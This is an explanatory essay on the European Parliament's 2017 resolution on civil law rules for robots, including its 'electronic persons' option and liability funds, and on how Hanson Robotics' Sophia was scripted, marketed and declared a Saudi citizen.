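# Robot Publicity, Expert Protest and the First AI Laws

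## Legal persons, liability and the order of events

In law a robot is a thing. Somebody owns it, somebody is responsible for what it does, and it cannot sign a lease. In the second half of the 2010s legislators began to ask whether this should always be so, and the question reached the public alongside robot shows. In February 2017 the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, asked the European Commission, the Union's executive, to consider whether the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". In October 2017 Saudi Arabia unexpectedly declared a talking robot named Sophia a citizen. In April 2018 more than 150 experts wrote to the Commission to protest against any legal personality for robots. Laws aimed specifically at artificial intelligence followed over the next few years.

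The dates alone rule out some links in the apparent chain from a stunt to a scare to a law. Testing the others requires some legal background.

### Persons in law

In law, a "person" is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds (Chesterman, 2026, *From Slaves to Synths*). A natural person is a human being, who has the status simply by being human. A legal person (Chesterman's term is "juridical person") is anything else that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

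A company is the usual example of a legal person. If two sisters set up a bakery as a company, the company signs the lease, owns the oven and owes money to the flour merchant. If a loaf makes a customer ill, the customer sues the company, and if the company fails, its creditors ordinarily cannot take the sisters' savings. Judges can remove that protection where the owners have used it for fraud. Legislators gave companies this status because it is useful, not because anyone thinks they have feelings. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it too.

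An electronic person would be a new entry on this list. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member of the European Parliament who drafted its text on robots, at first left the category open. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether lawmakers should create a new category. Companies are the natural comparison, but every company has humans behind it who make its decisions and put in its money. If a driverless car were a person in its own right, Chesterman argues, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which owns nothing. Supporters can answer that insurance or a compensation fund would cover the claim. The dispute would then be about who pays into the fund and whether the manufacturer's duty ends there.

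Unlike legal personality, which determines who can own property and owe obligations, citizenship ties a person to a state. It usually brings a right to live there, a passport and, where there are elections, a vote. The bakery is a legal person but has none of these. In Saudi Arabia, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), citizens also receive generous yearly sums from oil revenue, and the kingdom rarely naturalises foreigners. The Culture and Information Ministry confirmed that Sophia was a citizen but did not answer DW's question about what benefits the robot would receive. It was therefore unclear whether Sophia had acquired any rights, or even the legal personality that citizenship presupposes.

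Anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to non-human things, makes these distinctions easy to miss. In the 1960s, people who typed to Eliza, a simple program posing as a therapist, often believed it understood them, even after learning that it only rephrased their own sentences. A robot with a face and a voice has the same effect, leading people to hear "person" as "human being" when the proposed legal status may be closer to a company's.

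### Who pays when a machine does harm

The European debate about electronic persons began as a debate about compensation. When someone is injured, the law has two main ways of deciding whether anyone else must pay.

Under fault liability, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. If a toaster sets fire to a kitchen, its owner must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by testing too little, which is hard to do from outside the factory. Strict liability is a duty to pay for damage without proof of carelessness. Since 1985 a European directive (a law that each member state must implement through its own legislation) has imposed it on producers of defective goods. The toaster's owner then needs to prove only the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

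Strict liability has limits. Under the British statute that implemented the directive, a producer is not liable for a defect that arose after it supplied the product, or that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences are important for machines that keep learning after they are sold.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses English law to show how this can affect a victim. Its reasoning can be illustrated with a courier who rides carelessly and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can sue the courier. They can also sue the courier's employer, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. If the firm replaces the courier with a self-steering delivery robot that hits the pedestrian in the same way, no employee has committed a wrong, and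 the robot cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The firm is then liable only if the pedestrian can prove that the firm itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the robot. The pedestrian's remaining option is to sue the manufacturer, which may argue that the robot learned the unsafe behaviour after delivery.

The liability gap is the claimed situation in which a machine does harm and no human has to answer for it under existing rules. It also rewards a firm for replacing a courier with a machine, because the risk passes from the firm to the pedestrian.

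In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a majority of the European Parliament claimed that where a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would not identify who must pay. Burton and colleagues make the narrower claim that manufacturers' liability fills only part of this gap in liability. The independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, set up by the Commission, found a smaller gap still. Its *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) concluded that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, though complex and self-learning systems could make some justified claims harder to win. For the courier's case, the group recommended that a firm using a machine in place of a human helper be liable just as it would be for the helper. It saw no need to make the machine a legal person.

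That remedy is the strongest reply to the argument for electronic persons, because it closes the gap in the example by changing one rule about employers. The gap is a reason to amend liability law, but justifying a new kind of legal person would require a further argument.

In 2024 the European Union replaced its 1985 product liability directive with one that, according to the European Parliament's summary, extends the definition of "product" to software. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than the original.

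### How a European law begins

In many national parliaments any member can introduce a bill. In the European Union the right to propose laws lies almost entirely with the Commission, according to the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, can amend and vote on a law only after the Commission has proposed it.

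The Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016). The request needs a majority of all the Parliament's members, not just of those voting. The Commission may decline, but it has to give its reasons. The Parliament makes the request in a legislative-initiative resolution, and the member who drafts it and steers it through, in this case Delvaux, is called the rapporteur. According to *The European Parliament as legislator*, the Commission must reply within three months. If it agrees, it has a year to produce a proposal, or it can include one in its work programme for the following year.

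The Commission is obliged only to answer Parliament's requests for legislation. By Parliament's own account, most of the requests it had adopted since 2011 had not led to an appropriate proposal by 2019. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the newly elected president of the Commission, pledged to respond to such requests with a legislative act, according to European Sources Online's *Parliament’s right of legislative initiative*. By then, the robotics resolution was more than two years old.

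The resolution of February 2017 was therefore not binding, and it created no duties for manufacturers or rights for robots. Its wording on electronic persons was weaker still. Members asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions, and the new status came last, as a long-term option. Journalists tended to simplify this. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) described the request as a report which noted that "electronic personalities" should be granted to robots.

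### The dates

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | Draft report with the idea of "electronic persons" | Mady Delvaux, for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee |
| 16 February 2017 | Resolution on civil law rules for robots | European Parliament |
| 25 October 2017 | Sophia declared a citizen | Saudi Arabia |
| 5 April 2018 | Open letter against legal personality for robots | Experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics |
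| 25 April 2018 | Strategy on artificial intelligence | European Commission |

The resolution came eight months before Sophia's citizenship, so the citizenship cannot have prompted it. Work on it began before the earliest date in the table. *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), an account by the Parliament's research service, traces it to a working group that the Legal Affairs Committee set up in January 2015 and that met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016. The phrase "electronic persons" was also in the headlines before the citizenship was announced. Fortune ran a Reuters story of 21 June 2016 as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), sixteen months before the date that Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017) gives for the announcement.

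The dates rule out only Sophia's citizenship as an influence on the working group. Hanson Robotics had built Sophia in 2015, and other lifelike robots were in the news while the group was meeting. The dates do not establish whether that earlier publicity influenced the members' ideas.

The dates also make the common label "publicity stunt", meaning an event staged mainly to win press attention, look too broad. Chesterman applies it to a group of gestures from 2017 that includes both Sophia's citizenship and the Parliament's resolution. The label fits the citizenship, which was announced on a conference stage with no later answer about what it meant, but it fits the resolution poorly, because that followed two years of committee work on liability and insurance.

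### Four tests of influence

Publicity may cause a change in the law, or merely accompany one that lawmakers would have made anyway. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases: the order of events, traces of the publicity in official texts, what the participants said, and whether lawmakers made similar changes in places without the publicity.

The order of events can rule out a cause but cannot prove one. Sophia's citizenship came after the resolution, so it cannot have been the cause. The open letter preceded the Commission's strategy by twenty days and may have affected a sentence in it. But the letter cannot explain why the strategy exists, because the Commission was already working on it before the letter went out, and European Sources Online's *Artificial intelligence for Europe* describes the strategy as a response to a call from the European Council, the assembly of the Union's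 heads of state and government.

Traces take more work. A trace is a name, phrase or change of wording that appears in an official document after an event but not before it. Delvaux's draft would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations"; the text that the European Parliament adopted dropped the rights but kept a responsibility to make good any damage. That change was made before 16 February 2017, more than a year before the open letter, so the letter could not have caused it. Traces can also mislead. Both versions open with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, but these ornamental references are poor evidence that fiction shaped the pages on insurance.

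The participants' statements are the richest evidence but the least reliable, because most participants had a side. Euronews (2018) reported that the signatories blamed the Parliament's idea on science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements", but they were describing other people's motives in order to defeat a proposal. Delvaux replied, in Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, that members had only asked the Commission to analyse the idea. The resolution's text supports her, though she too had reason to play the idea down. People are better witnesses to their own reasons, and Nathalie Nevejans, the French law lecturer who wrote the letter, explained hers to colleagues when she asked for signatures. Her appeal, later posted on a conference blog as *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans,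 2018), gave as reasons the resolution and the strategy that the Commission was then drafting. It does not mention Sophia, but it does say that she modelled her letter on Elon Musk's, which is direct evidence of one public campaign prompting another.

The last test is whether lawmakers in a place without the stunt or the letter did much the same thing at much the same time. If they did, the event probably made little difference. The European Parliament recorded in 2017 that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were considering rules for robotics and AI, and to some extent had already acted. Some regulation was therefore on its way before either Sophia's citizenship or the experts' letter. But places the event did not reach are hard to find. Sophia's citizenship was world news within days, so lawmakers outside Saudi Arabia could easily read about it too. The comparison is most useful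 where lawmakers had fixed their text before the news broke, or where they were dealing with a problem they would have faced anyway, such as who pays for a defective machine.

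## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots

On 20 January 2015, the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots with the narrow task of drafting rules of civil law, the branch of law under which people claim compensation from one another. Members from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment joined the group. The task grew, partly because the Legal Affairs Committee is responsible for ethical questions about new technologies as well as civil law, as Delvaux (2016) explained at the end of her draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. A text about who pays for accidents could therefore also cover dignity, privacy and the care of old people.

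Between 2012 and 2014, an EU-funded research project called RoboLaw, led by the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, had already examined how European law should treat new robots. It published guidelines for regulators in September 2014. The project studied self-driving cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. Delvaux's draft has a heading for each of these, and one more for drones. This suggests that the draft took its structure from legal scholarship and not from robot shows, though the evidence is only circumstantial because she did not mention RoboLaw.

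Delvaux's draft, dated 31 May 2016, had recitals (lettered statements of reasons that each begin with "whereas"), followed by 38 numbered paragraphs and an annex on what the requested law should contain. Six other committees sent opinions in October and November. Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's records, lists 926 amendments in its file on the resolution. On 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee adopted a much longer version by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament amended it again and passed it on 16 February.

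### Six ways to pay a victim

In paragraph 59 of the final text, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study six possible solutions, lettered (a) to (f), before proposing a law. A law could combine several of them. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist and her phone.

Under option (a), the producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and the pedestrian would claim from the insurer. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay the claim, but it does not settle whose mistake the insurer is covering. Motor insurance covers the acts and failures of humans, and a delivery robot has no driver. Members therefore added in paragraph 57 that insurance for robots should take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

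Option (b) is a compensation fund, which would pay the pedestrian if nobody had insured the robot. In Delvaux's draft, the fund would also hold investments, donations and payments that the robot received for its services. The committee deleted this second purpose but kept the words "not only", so in the adopted version the fund would "not only" compensate victims, with no second purpose given.

Option (c) would mainly benefit companies. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund, or who joined the others in buying insurance, would have limited liability. If the money ran out, the pedestrian might not recover the full price of her phone. The limit should not apply to compensation for her wrist, because in paragraph 52 members ruled out restricting compensation for anything other than property damage merely because a machine had caused it. Delvaux's draft included this distinction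 in the option itself, but the final text splits it between two paragraphs.

Under option (d), the Commission was to consider whether to create one fund for all advanced robots or a separate fund for each category. A single fund would spread the risk, so makers of surgical robots would help pay for accidents with delivery robots. With separate funds, contributions for each category would cover only its own accidents, but a fund for a small and dangerous category could run out of money. The Commission was also to consider whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on sale, or periodically throughout its life. Periodic payments would suit machines that learn, since their risks may appear only after years of use.

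Option (e) would give every robot a registration number linked to its fund. The pedestrian could look up the number in a public register to find out who had contributed to the fund and what limits applied to claims for property damage. This option most directly addresses the liability gap that members had claimed in the recitals, because the pedestrian would at least have a list of names.

Only option (f) would make the robot itself liable. Members asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the "status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The pedestrian could then sue the robot, but could recover no more than the robot had, and that money would have to come from the insurance or the fund in the other options. Delvaux's deleted passage on investments and payments was the only one that explained how a robot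 might acquire more money.

Still, one argument for (f) is that the pedestrian would have a single defendant and would not have to work out whether the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user was to blame. Compulsory insurance and a register would give her nearly the same advantage without creating a new kind of person. Electronic personhood might matter more for contracts, because members also worried about machines that choose their own trading partners and agree terms with them. They did not say how this status would solve that problem.

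Members wrote in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". This is compatible with paragraph 59(f), which is about a distant future, but anyone who read only 59(f) would have misjudged the Parliament's position.

Paragraph 56 also reverses the most radical idea in the draft. Delvaux had proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy, the lower the responsibility of the other parties should be, so a company could have reduced its liability by building a more autonomous robot. The committee rewrote the sentence so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of whoever trained the robot, and added the clause about humans. Another change was less favorable to victims. Delvaux had wanted strict liability as the rule, but the committee let the Commission choose between that and a "risk management" approach, which places liability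 on whoever is best able to reduce the risk.

The annex is the best guide to what members wanted in a law, and none of its three versions mentions electronic persons. It recommends compulsory insurance and a fund. It also proposes a code of conduct for robotics engineers, under which humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. Delvaux included that statement in her first draft, along with her proposal for electronic persons.

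### What the committee and the plenary removed

The committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), lets readers date each cut.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee, January 2017 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intelligence | Possible "within the space of a few decades", with a possible threat to the survival of the species | Possible "in the long-term"; no threat to survival | As in January |
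| Self-aware robots | Mentioned as a future possibility | Removed | Absent |
| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations" | A duty to make good damage, "in the long run" | As in January |
| Company reports on their use of robots | Tentative in paragraph 23, compulsory in the annex | Removed | Absent |
| Basic income | Member states should seriously consider it | One subject for a wider debate | Removed |
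| Tax on robots | Absent | An idea to examine | Removed |
| Collective claims by consumers | Absent | A seventh option in paragraph 59 | Removed |

In January the committee cut back the draft's passages about the distant future. Delvaux had written that AI might outgrow human intelligence in a way that, without preparation, could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". The committee kept this possibility but moved it to the long term and removed the warning about the consequences. It also deleted a forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity".

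Delvaux had mentioned self-awareness only in passing. She cited the novelist Isaac Asimov's 1940s laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. She wrote that until robots became self-aware, "if ever", the laws applied to the people who design, make and operate them. The committee kept the statement that the laws apply to these people but removed the condition about self-awareness. It also added "absence of life in the biological sense" to the features that define a smart robot.

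The committee removed the phrase "specific rights and obligations" at the same meeting. Gènéthique's *European Parliament*, an article in a French bioethics newsletter that opposed the text, identifies the change as compromise amendment 47, one of 64 compromises that the committee adopted that day. By then the committee had received a study it commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, who argued against treating robots as legal persons. Under the new wording, a robot could owe a debt but had no rights, which is unusual for a legal person. Companies, for example, have duties because they also have property and can defend it in court.

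The committee dropped the sentence about survival but still addressed the fear of losing control. It inserted a new paragraph 3, which called it essential that humans "have control over intelligent machines at all times". It also asked for research into the possible long-term risks of AI, whereas Delvaux had asked for studies whose results could be checked in the short term. Both passages are in the final resolution. Members thus replaced a prediction with a principle, which was easier for a committee of lawyers to defend.

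The other committees contributed much of this new material. The line that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them came almost word for word from the industry committee. The civil liberties committee had warned of harmful dependence on robots that arouse an emotional response. It had also repeated the Parliament's demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in an opinion passed by 47 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Legal Affairs Committee left this demand out of its text, which dealt with robots for civil use.

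The Legal Affairs Committee's edits also reflected industry's interests. The committee added the phrase "without stifling innovation" to an opening recital and wrote a similar caution into three others. It removed the proposal that would have burdened ordinary companies most, a requirement in Delvaux's annex that they disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by replacing staff, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. The employment committee had wanted the Commission at least to explore such a notification system, but the Legal Affairs Committee did not take that up.

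Members made all the January cuts themselves, in the ordinary course of amendment, months before Sophia's citizenship and the experts' open letter.

### The plenary vote and the robot tax

On 16 February the dispute was about jobs. Delvaux had prepared for it in the previous day's debate, where she asked for a rational discussion, informed by experts, of a universal income and ways to pay for it (European Parliament, 2017). She did not want that discussion shut down before it had begun.

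Members rejected the passage on basic income by 328 votes to 286, with eight abstentions, according to BIEN (2017), the Basic Income Earth Network, which campaigns for the idea. Delvaux personally supported a basic income, but the passage only proposed a debate about it. According to il manifesto's *European Parliament no to basic income yes to rules for robots*, the centre-right, liberal and conservative groups opposed the passage, while the socialists and the radical left supported it.

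At the same sitting, the Parliament deleted a suggestion to examine a robot tax. The suggestion had not been in Delvaux's first draft, though the draft did include a recital on the danger that robots would take over much of the work that humans do. Welfare and pension systems draw much of their money from wages, so they would lose income just as more people needed them. The committee extended the recital to warn that new jobs might not fully replace the lost ones, and it suggested examining a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using one, to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs. The committee kept this idea separate from the basic income, although the article in il manifesto presents the tax as the means of funding it. The Parliament did not vote down a worked-out tax, although a reader might suppose that it did from the Reuters headline that Kirkpatrick (2017), in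 *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax*, passed on to the robotics community.

The committee's version had included both a pessimistic and an optimistic view of jobs. The plenary removed the pessimistic view and kept the optimistic one, which held that technology had raised employment for 200 years and that employment grows faster in occupations that use computers more. It also kept a recital about a shrinking middle class and the concentration of wealth in few hands, and a request that the Commission study how automation would affect social security. The resolution therefore still included concerns about jobs, but none of the remedies that might have cost employers or taxpayers money. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* reported Delvaux's complaint that the three groups had refused to consider harm to the job market. Agence Europe's *European Parliament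 rejects idea of basic universal income* described her as embittered by the amendments to her text.

By contrast, the plenary adopted the clause on electronic persons unchanged. Parltrack lists 27 recorded votes on separate passages before the vote on the whole resolution. Two of them concerned the recital that raises the question of a new legal category for robots, and that recital also passed unchanged. Some members evidently objected to it, but they had fewer votes than the opponents of basic income.

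Sources give different totals for the vote. The European Parliament's (2017) press release, issued at 14:56 on the day of the vote, gave 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. Agence Europe and il manifesto reported the same numbers. Parliament's procedure database lists 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats that count. Gènéthique's *Delvaux report adopted* gives a third count, 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions.

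The third figure cannot be right, because the resolution needed 376 votes, a majority of Parliament's 751 seats. It may belong to one of the votes on separate passages. Of the other two, 396 to 123 is better supported. The press service published it within hours and the reporters who covered the sitting used it, though they may have copied it from the press release. The larger figure goes back to a single summary. The resolution would have passed comfortably with 451 votes, but 396 exceeded the threshold by only 20. Because the threshold was a majority of all members, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

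### How much of the resolution was about persons

The final text has 68 numbered paragraphs, which divide by subject as follows.

| Subject | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Liability | 11 |
| Cars, drones and other transport | 7 |
| Education and jobs | 6 |
| Ethical principles | 5 |
| Repair and enhancement of the human body | 5 |
| Data and intellectual property | 4 |
| Medical robots | 3 |
| Care robots | 2 |
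| Everything else, including research, standards and a European agency | 25 |

Electronic persons are the subject of one of six options listed in one of the resolution's eleven paragraphs on liability, and that option is 58 words long. One of the 35 recitals raises the question of whether the law needs a new category. Cars get more attention than the table shows, since three of the paragraphs on international law are about road traffic. Members said the car industry needed common rules more urgently than any other sector.

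The number of paragraphs on a topic measures how much attention it received, but a short clause can matter more than a long chapter on satellite navigation. Creating electronic persons, a new kind of legal person, would have been the largest legal change in the document. Members included the idea only in a list of things to study, though, while they asked for insurance in their recommendations for the law.

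### How the press told it

Most of the excited coverage dates from January, when the committee voted. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* collects the headlines of 12 January. Politico's was "MEPs fear the rise of the robots", EurActiv's mentioned "free cash" as a remedy for job-killing robots, and the BBC asked about legal status and a kill switch. Euronews' *MEPs demand EU-wide rules on robots and AI* (2017) was calmer and mentioned driverless cars and robot surgeons.

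The Parliament's press office had chosen some of these themes itself. *Robots* (European Parliament, 2017), the committee's press release, covers both "kill" switches and electronic persons. The switches came from the annex's advice that designers build in an obvious way to turn a robot off. Factory machines have met this routine safety requirement for decades, but next to a sentence about robots as persons it can read like a precaution against revolt.

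Some reporters also quoted an outdated draft. MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017), a repost of a news story, reported that the committee had voted for electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", words that the committee had just removed. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* quoted the report as calling current rules "insufficient". Delvaux had used that word about the liability rules in May 2016, but the committee had turned her statement into a question. Reporters probably used the old draft because it was available on the day of the vote and was more dramatic. The committee's consolidated report is dated 27 January, fifteen days later.

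The Daily Mail illustrated the story with pictures of the Terminator. Michael Szollosy, a researcher at the University of Sheffield who studies how people imagine robots, argued that the Parliament had encouraged such coverage by mentioning Frankenstein and the Golem in the first recital, which leads readers to expect monsters.

He has a point about the drafting. The recital adds nothing to the legal argument, yet it is unchanged in all three versions. Members who cut the reference to the survival of the species had two chances to cut the one to Frankenstein. But the recital only partly explains the coverage. Newspapers put the Terminator beside robot stories long before 2017. The phrase "electronic persons" was enough for a headline on its own, as the Reuters story of June 2016 had shown, and the headlines about free cash had nothing to do with Frankenstein.

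Those who opposed the resolution on religious and family-policy grounds read it much as the tabloids did. After the plenary vote, Gènéthique quoted the group Europe for Family as saying that members had taken the Parliament into a "fictitious transhumanist world" where machines equal or surpass humans. Paragraph 56 and the reference to the absence of biological life would have been a fair answer to that criticism. Some members, however, used grand language themselves. In the explanations of vote published by the European Parliament (2017), Andrejs Mamikins, a socialist member from Latvia, welcomed a discussion of "the future of mankind" before turning to liability, which he called the central issue.

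### What the resolution got right

The resolution deserves a better reputation than its coverage gave it. It raised liability with the Commission fourteen months before the Commission published its AI strategy, in terms that a law could use: who insures, who contributes to a fund, and how a victim finds out whom to claim from. The committee also corrected the draft on an important point by adding a recital acknowledging that existing product liability rules apply to robots. That recital is followed directly by the claim that those rules fail for autonomous machines, but members offered no case in which a court had turned a victim away. The proposal for electronic persons depends on this claim, which is the weakest part of the argument.

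The European Parliament wanted it always to be possible to give the reasons for any decision taken with the help of AI that substantially affects a person's life. It also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the machine's decisions, and accident investigators to have access to source code. In the same paragraph of the resolution, members asked that it always be possible to reduce a system's computations to a form humans can understand, which engineers could not do for large neural networks in 2017. Taken literally, this requirement would have kept many of the systems then coming into use away from important decisions. It was nonetheless an early and clear statement of what people affected by a decision are entitled to.

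Members were also early to raise concerns about emotional attachment to robots. Delvaux had mentioned in her explanatory notes that vulnerable people may develop feelings for care robots. The committee moved this concern into the new paragraph 3 of the main text and named children, the elderly and people with disabilities. In the paragraphs on care, members accepted that robots could take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for patients, but warned that replacing people altogether could dehumanise care. The headlines ignored these sober observations, although they concerned products that companies were already selling.

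The annex's proposed rules for designers also include an instruction, almost unnoticed at the time, to ensure that robots are "identifiable as robots when interacting with humans". Delvaux had included it in May 2016, and the committee and the plenary left it unaltered. It was effectively a disclosure duty, though without legal force. Fifteen months after the plenary vote, an American technology company demonstrated a machine that telephoned people without telling them what it was.

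## Sophia, the robot declared a Saudi citizen

Sophia was clearly a robot. Hanson Robotics, a small company in Hong Kong, gave it a woman's face but covered the back of its head with clear plastic, full of holes to let out heat. It would have met the European Parliament's wish for robots to be identifiable as robots. But audiences could not see who had chosen its words, which matters because ministers, United Nations officials and at least one member of a national parliament held public conversations with it.

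The most detailed account of how those conversations worked comes from Thomas Riccio, a professor of performing arts at the University of Texas at Dallas. David Hanson, the company's founder, was his doctoral student, and Riccio began writing characters for Hanson's robots in 2005. He became the company's creative director in 2018 and stayed for about a year. In *Sophia Robot*, Riccio (2021) defends the machine as a work of art but is candid about the writing behind it. He had not yet rejoined the company in October 2017, so his report of what happened in Riyadh is second-hand.

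### Who wrote the words

Riccio quotes a description by Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, of three ways of running Sophia.

The simplest tool was a script editor. Staff wrote a speech in advance, set it on a timeline and played it on the day. They sometimes did the same for interviews when the journalist had supplied the questions. At a graduation ceremony at the Rhode Island School of Design, the robot asked the school's president when it could start as a student, and she answered that there was an application process. Riccio had written this banter and rehearsed it with the president.

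In unscripted conversation, Sophia was a chatbot. The robot sent a recording of the question over the internet to Google's servers, which returned it as text without punctuation. The dialogue software searched the text for keywords and picked a reply from a large stock of templates. Tags in the text triggered motors in the face to make the robot smile, frown or nod. Goertzel credited the program with a limited understanding of context, and wrote that it occasionally took an answer from a website or generated one at random. Audrey Brown, one of the character's first writers, said it worked best with American English. Some British people put on an American accent to get better answers. The program could not handle sentences with three or four clauses.

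Goertzel's most ambitious system was OpenCog, which he intended as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human-like range of abilities. He said it was still mostly in research and development. The appearances that Riccio describes in detail used scripts, the chatbot or both.

Riccio reports that at first 90 per cent of Sophia's events were scripted. The figure comes from Jeanne Lim, the company's marketing chief and later its chief executive, and Riccio does not explain how she counted. At the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 2017, the robot delivered a prepared twenty-minute speech about intolerance, then answered questions as a chatbot and made the audience laugh. As the software improved, the company relied more on such mixtures of scripted speech and chatbot replies. Whether Sophia was scripted therefore varied by event, and both admirers and critics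 could point to real examples.

### How the character hid the faults

The company programmed Sophia to move its head, face and hands while the software searched for a reply, because a pause of several seconds would have spoiled the effect. More than thirty small motors, many of them attached to the inside of the face, could furrow the brow or purse the lips, and people took these expressions as a sign that it was thinking. Cameras let Sophia turn towards a person and, by 2019, recognise about thirty people by their faces and greet them by name.

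Riccio had learned to disguise errors while working on earlier robots. When a Hanson robot modelled on Albert Einstein could not follow a conversation, it gave a stock apology about being lost in thought over black holes. The writers gave Sophia the backstory of an eager, innocent robot that was only a few years old and "still learning", and Riccio found that people then sympathised with its mistakes. *Soulful Robots*, an article by the Singapore government agency GovTech on a conference in May 2017, reports that Sophia's lines invited the audience to come and teach it so that it could grow.

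The backstory had some basis, since the software could add words and phrases to its database when people used them repeatedly. Riccio compares this to the way a spelling checker picks up a writer's habits. But the backstory also made the robot hard to judge, because the audience took a good answer as a sign of intelligence and a bad one as a sign of youth.

The writers also produced the lines that made Sophia sound dangerous. In a televised interview, Hanson asked the robot whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it said that it did. On *The Tonight Show* in April 2017, it described a game it had just won as the start of its plan to dominate the human race. Riccio attributes such lines to Brown and writes that they drew media attention, as Brown intended. Newspapers were therefore repeating one of the oldest fears about robots, that they will turn on their makers, in lines written by the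 manufacturer's own copywriter.

### A paid public career

Sophia first spoke in the company's laboratory in February 2016, and its public career began a month later.

| Date | Event | The robot's part |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | South by Southwest festival, Austin | Public debut |
| 7 June 2017 | AI for Good summit, Geneva | Presentation |
| 11 October 2017 | United Nations headquarters, New York | Conversation with Amina J. Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General |
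| 25 October 2017 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh | Panel talk and citizenship |
| November 2017 | United Nations Development Programme | Title of "Innovation Champion" |
| 30 January 2018 | Forum on AI, Seoul | Conversation with Park Young-sun, a member of parliament |
| March 2018 | NATO's command for military transformation | Speech |
| June 2018 | Morals and Machines conference, Dresden | Meeting with Angela Merkel, the German chancellor |
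| July 2018 | Technology fair, Addis Ababa | Speech in Amharic |

Sophia appeared at two United Nations events before the trip to Riyadh. One was the Geneva summit, hosted by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. The other was a joint meeting in New York of a General Assembly committee and the UN's Economic and Social Council. The UN had therefore already treated the robot as a guest speaker and made it respectable before Saudi Arabia chose it. Within weeks of the citizenship, the UN Development Programme gave Sophia a title, the first that any UN body had given to something not human.

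According to Riccio, clients paid $30,000 to $50,000 for Sophia to appear for one to three days, and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial. A telephone maker, an airline and a Romanian bank used the robot in advertising or promotions. Demand was high enough that the company built copies. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, four or five Sophias were travelling at the same time, each slightly different and each costing $200,000 or more to make.

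### The announcement in Riyadh

The Future Investment Initiative was a conference at which Saudi Arabia presented itself to foreign investors. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman wanted the economy to outlast oil, and the government used the event to promote Neom, a planned city and business zone in the north-west with a budget of $500 billion. Its planners expected that robots would one day outnumber people there. Sophia appeared on 25 October 2017 on a panel called "Thinking Machines", according to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Andrew Ross Sorkin, a New York Times columnist and presenter on the business channel CNBC, interviewed the robot.

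Sorkin's interview was light. WGBH (2017), a public broadcaster in Boston, highlighted the robot's remark that it enjoyed the company of smart people who were also rich and powerful. *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (Korosec, 2017) reports that when the conversation turned to the dangers of AI, the robot joked at the expense of Elon Musk, who had been warning that AI could threaten humanity. Delegates held up their phones to film. Sorkin then broke in with what he presented as news, telling the robot, "you have been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". The robot thanked the kingdom and called the distinction unique and historic.

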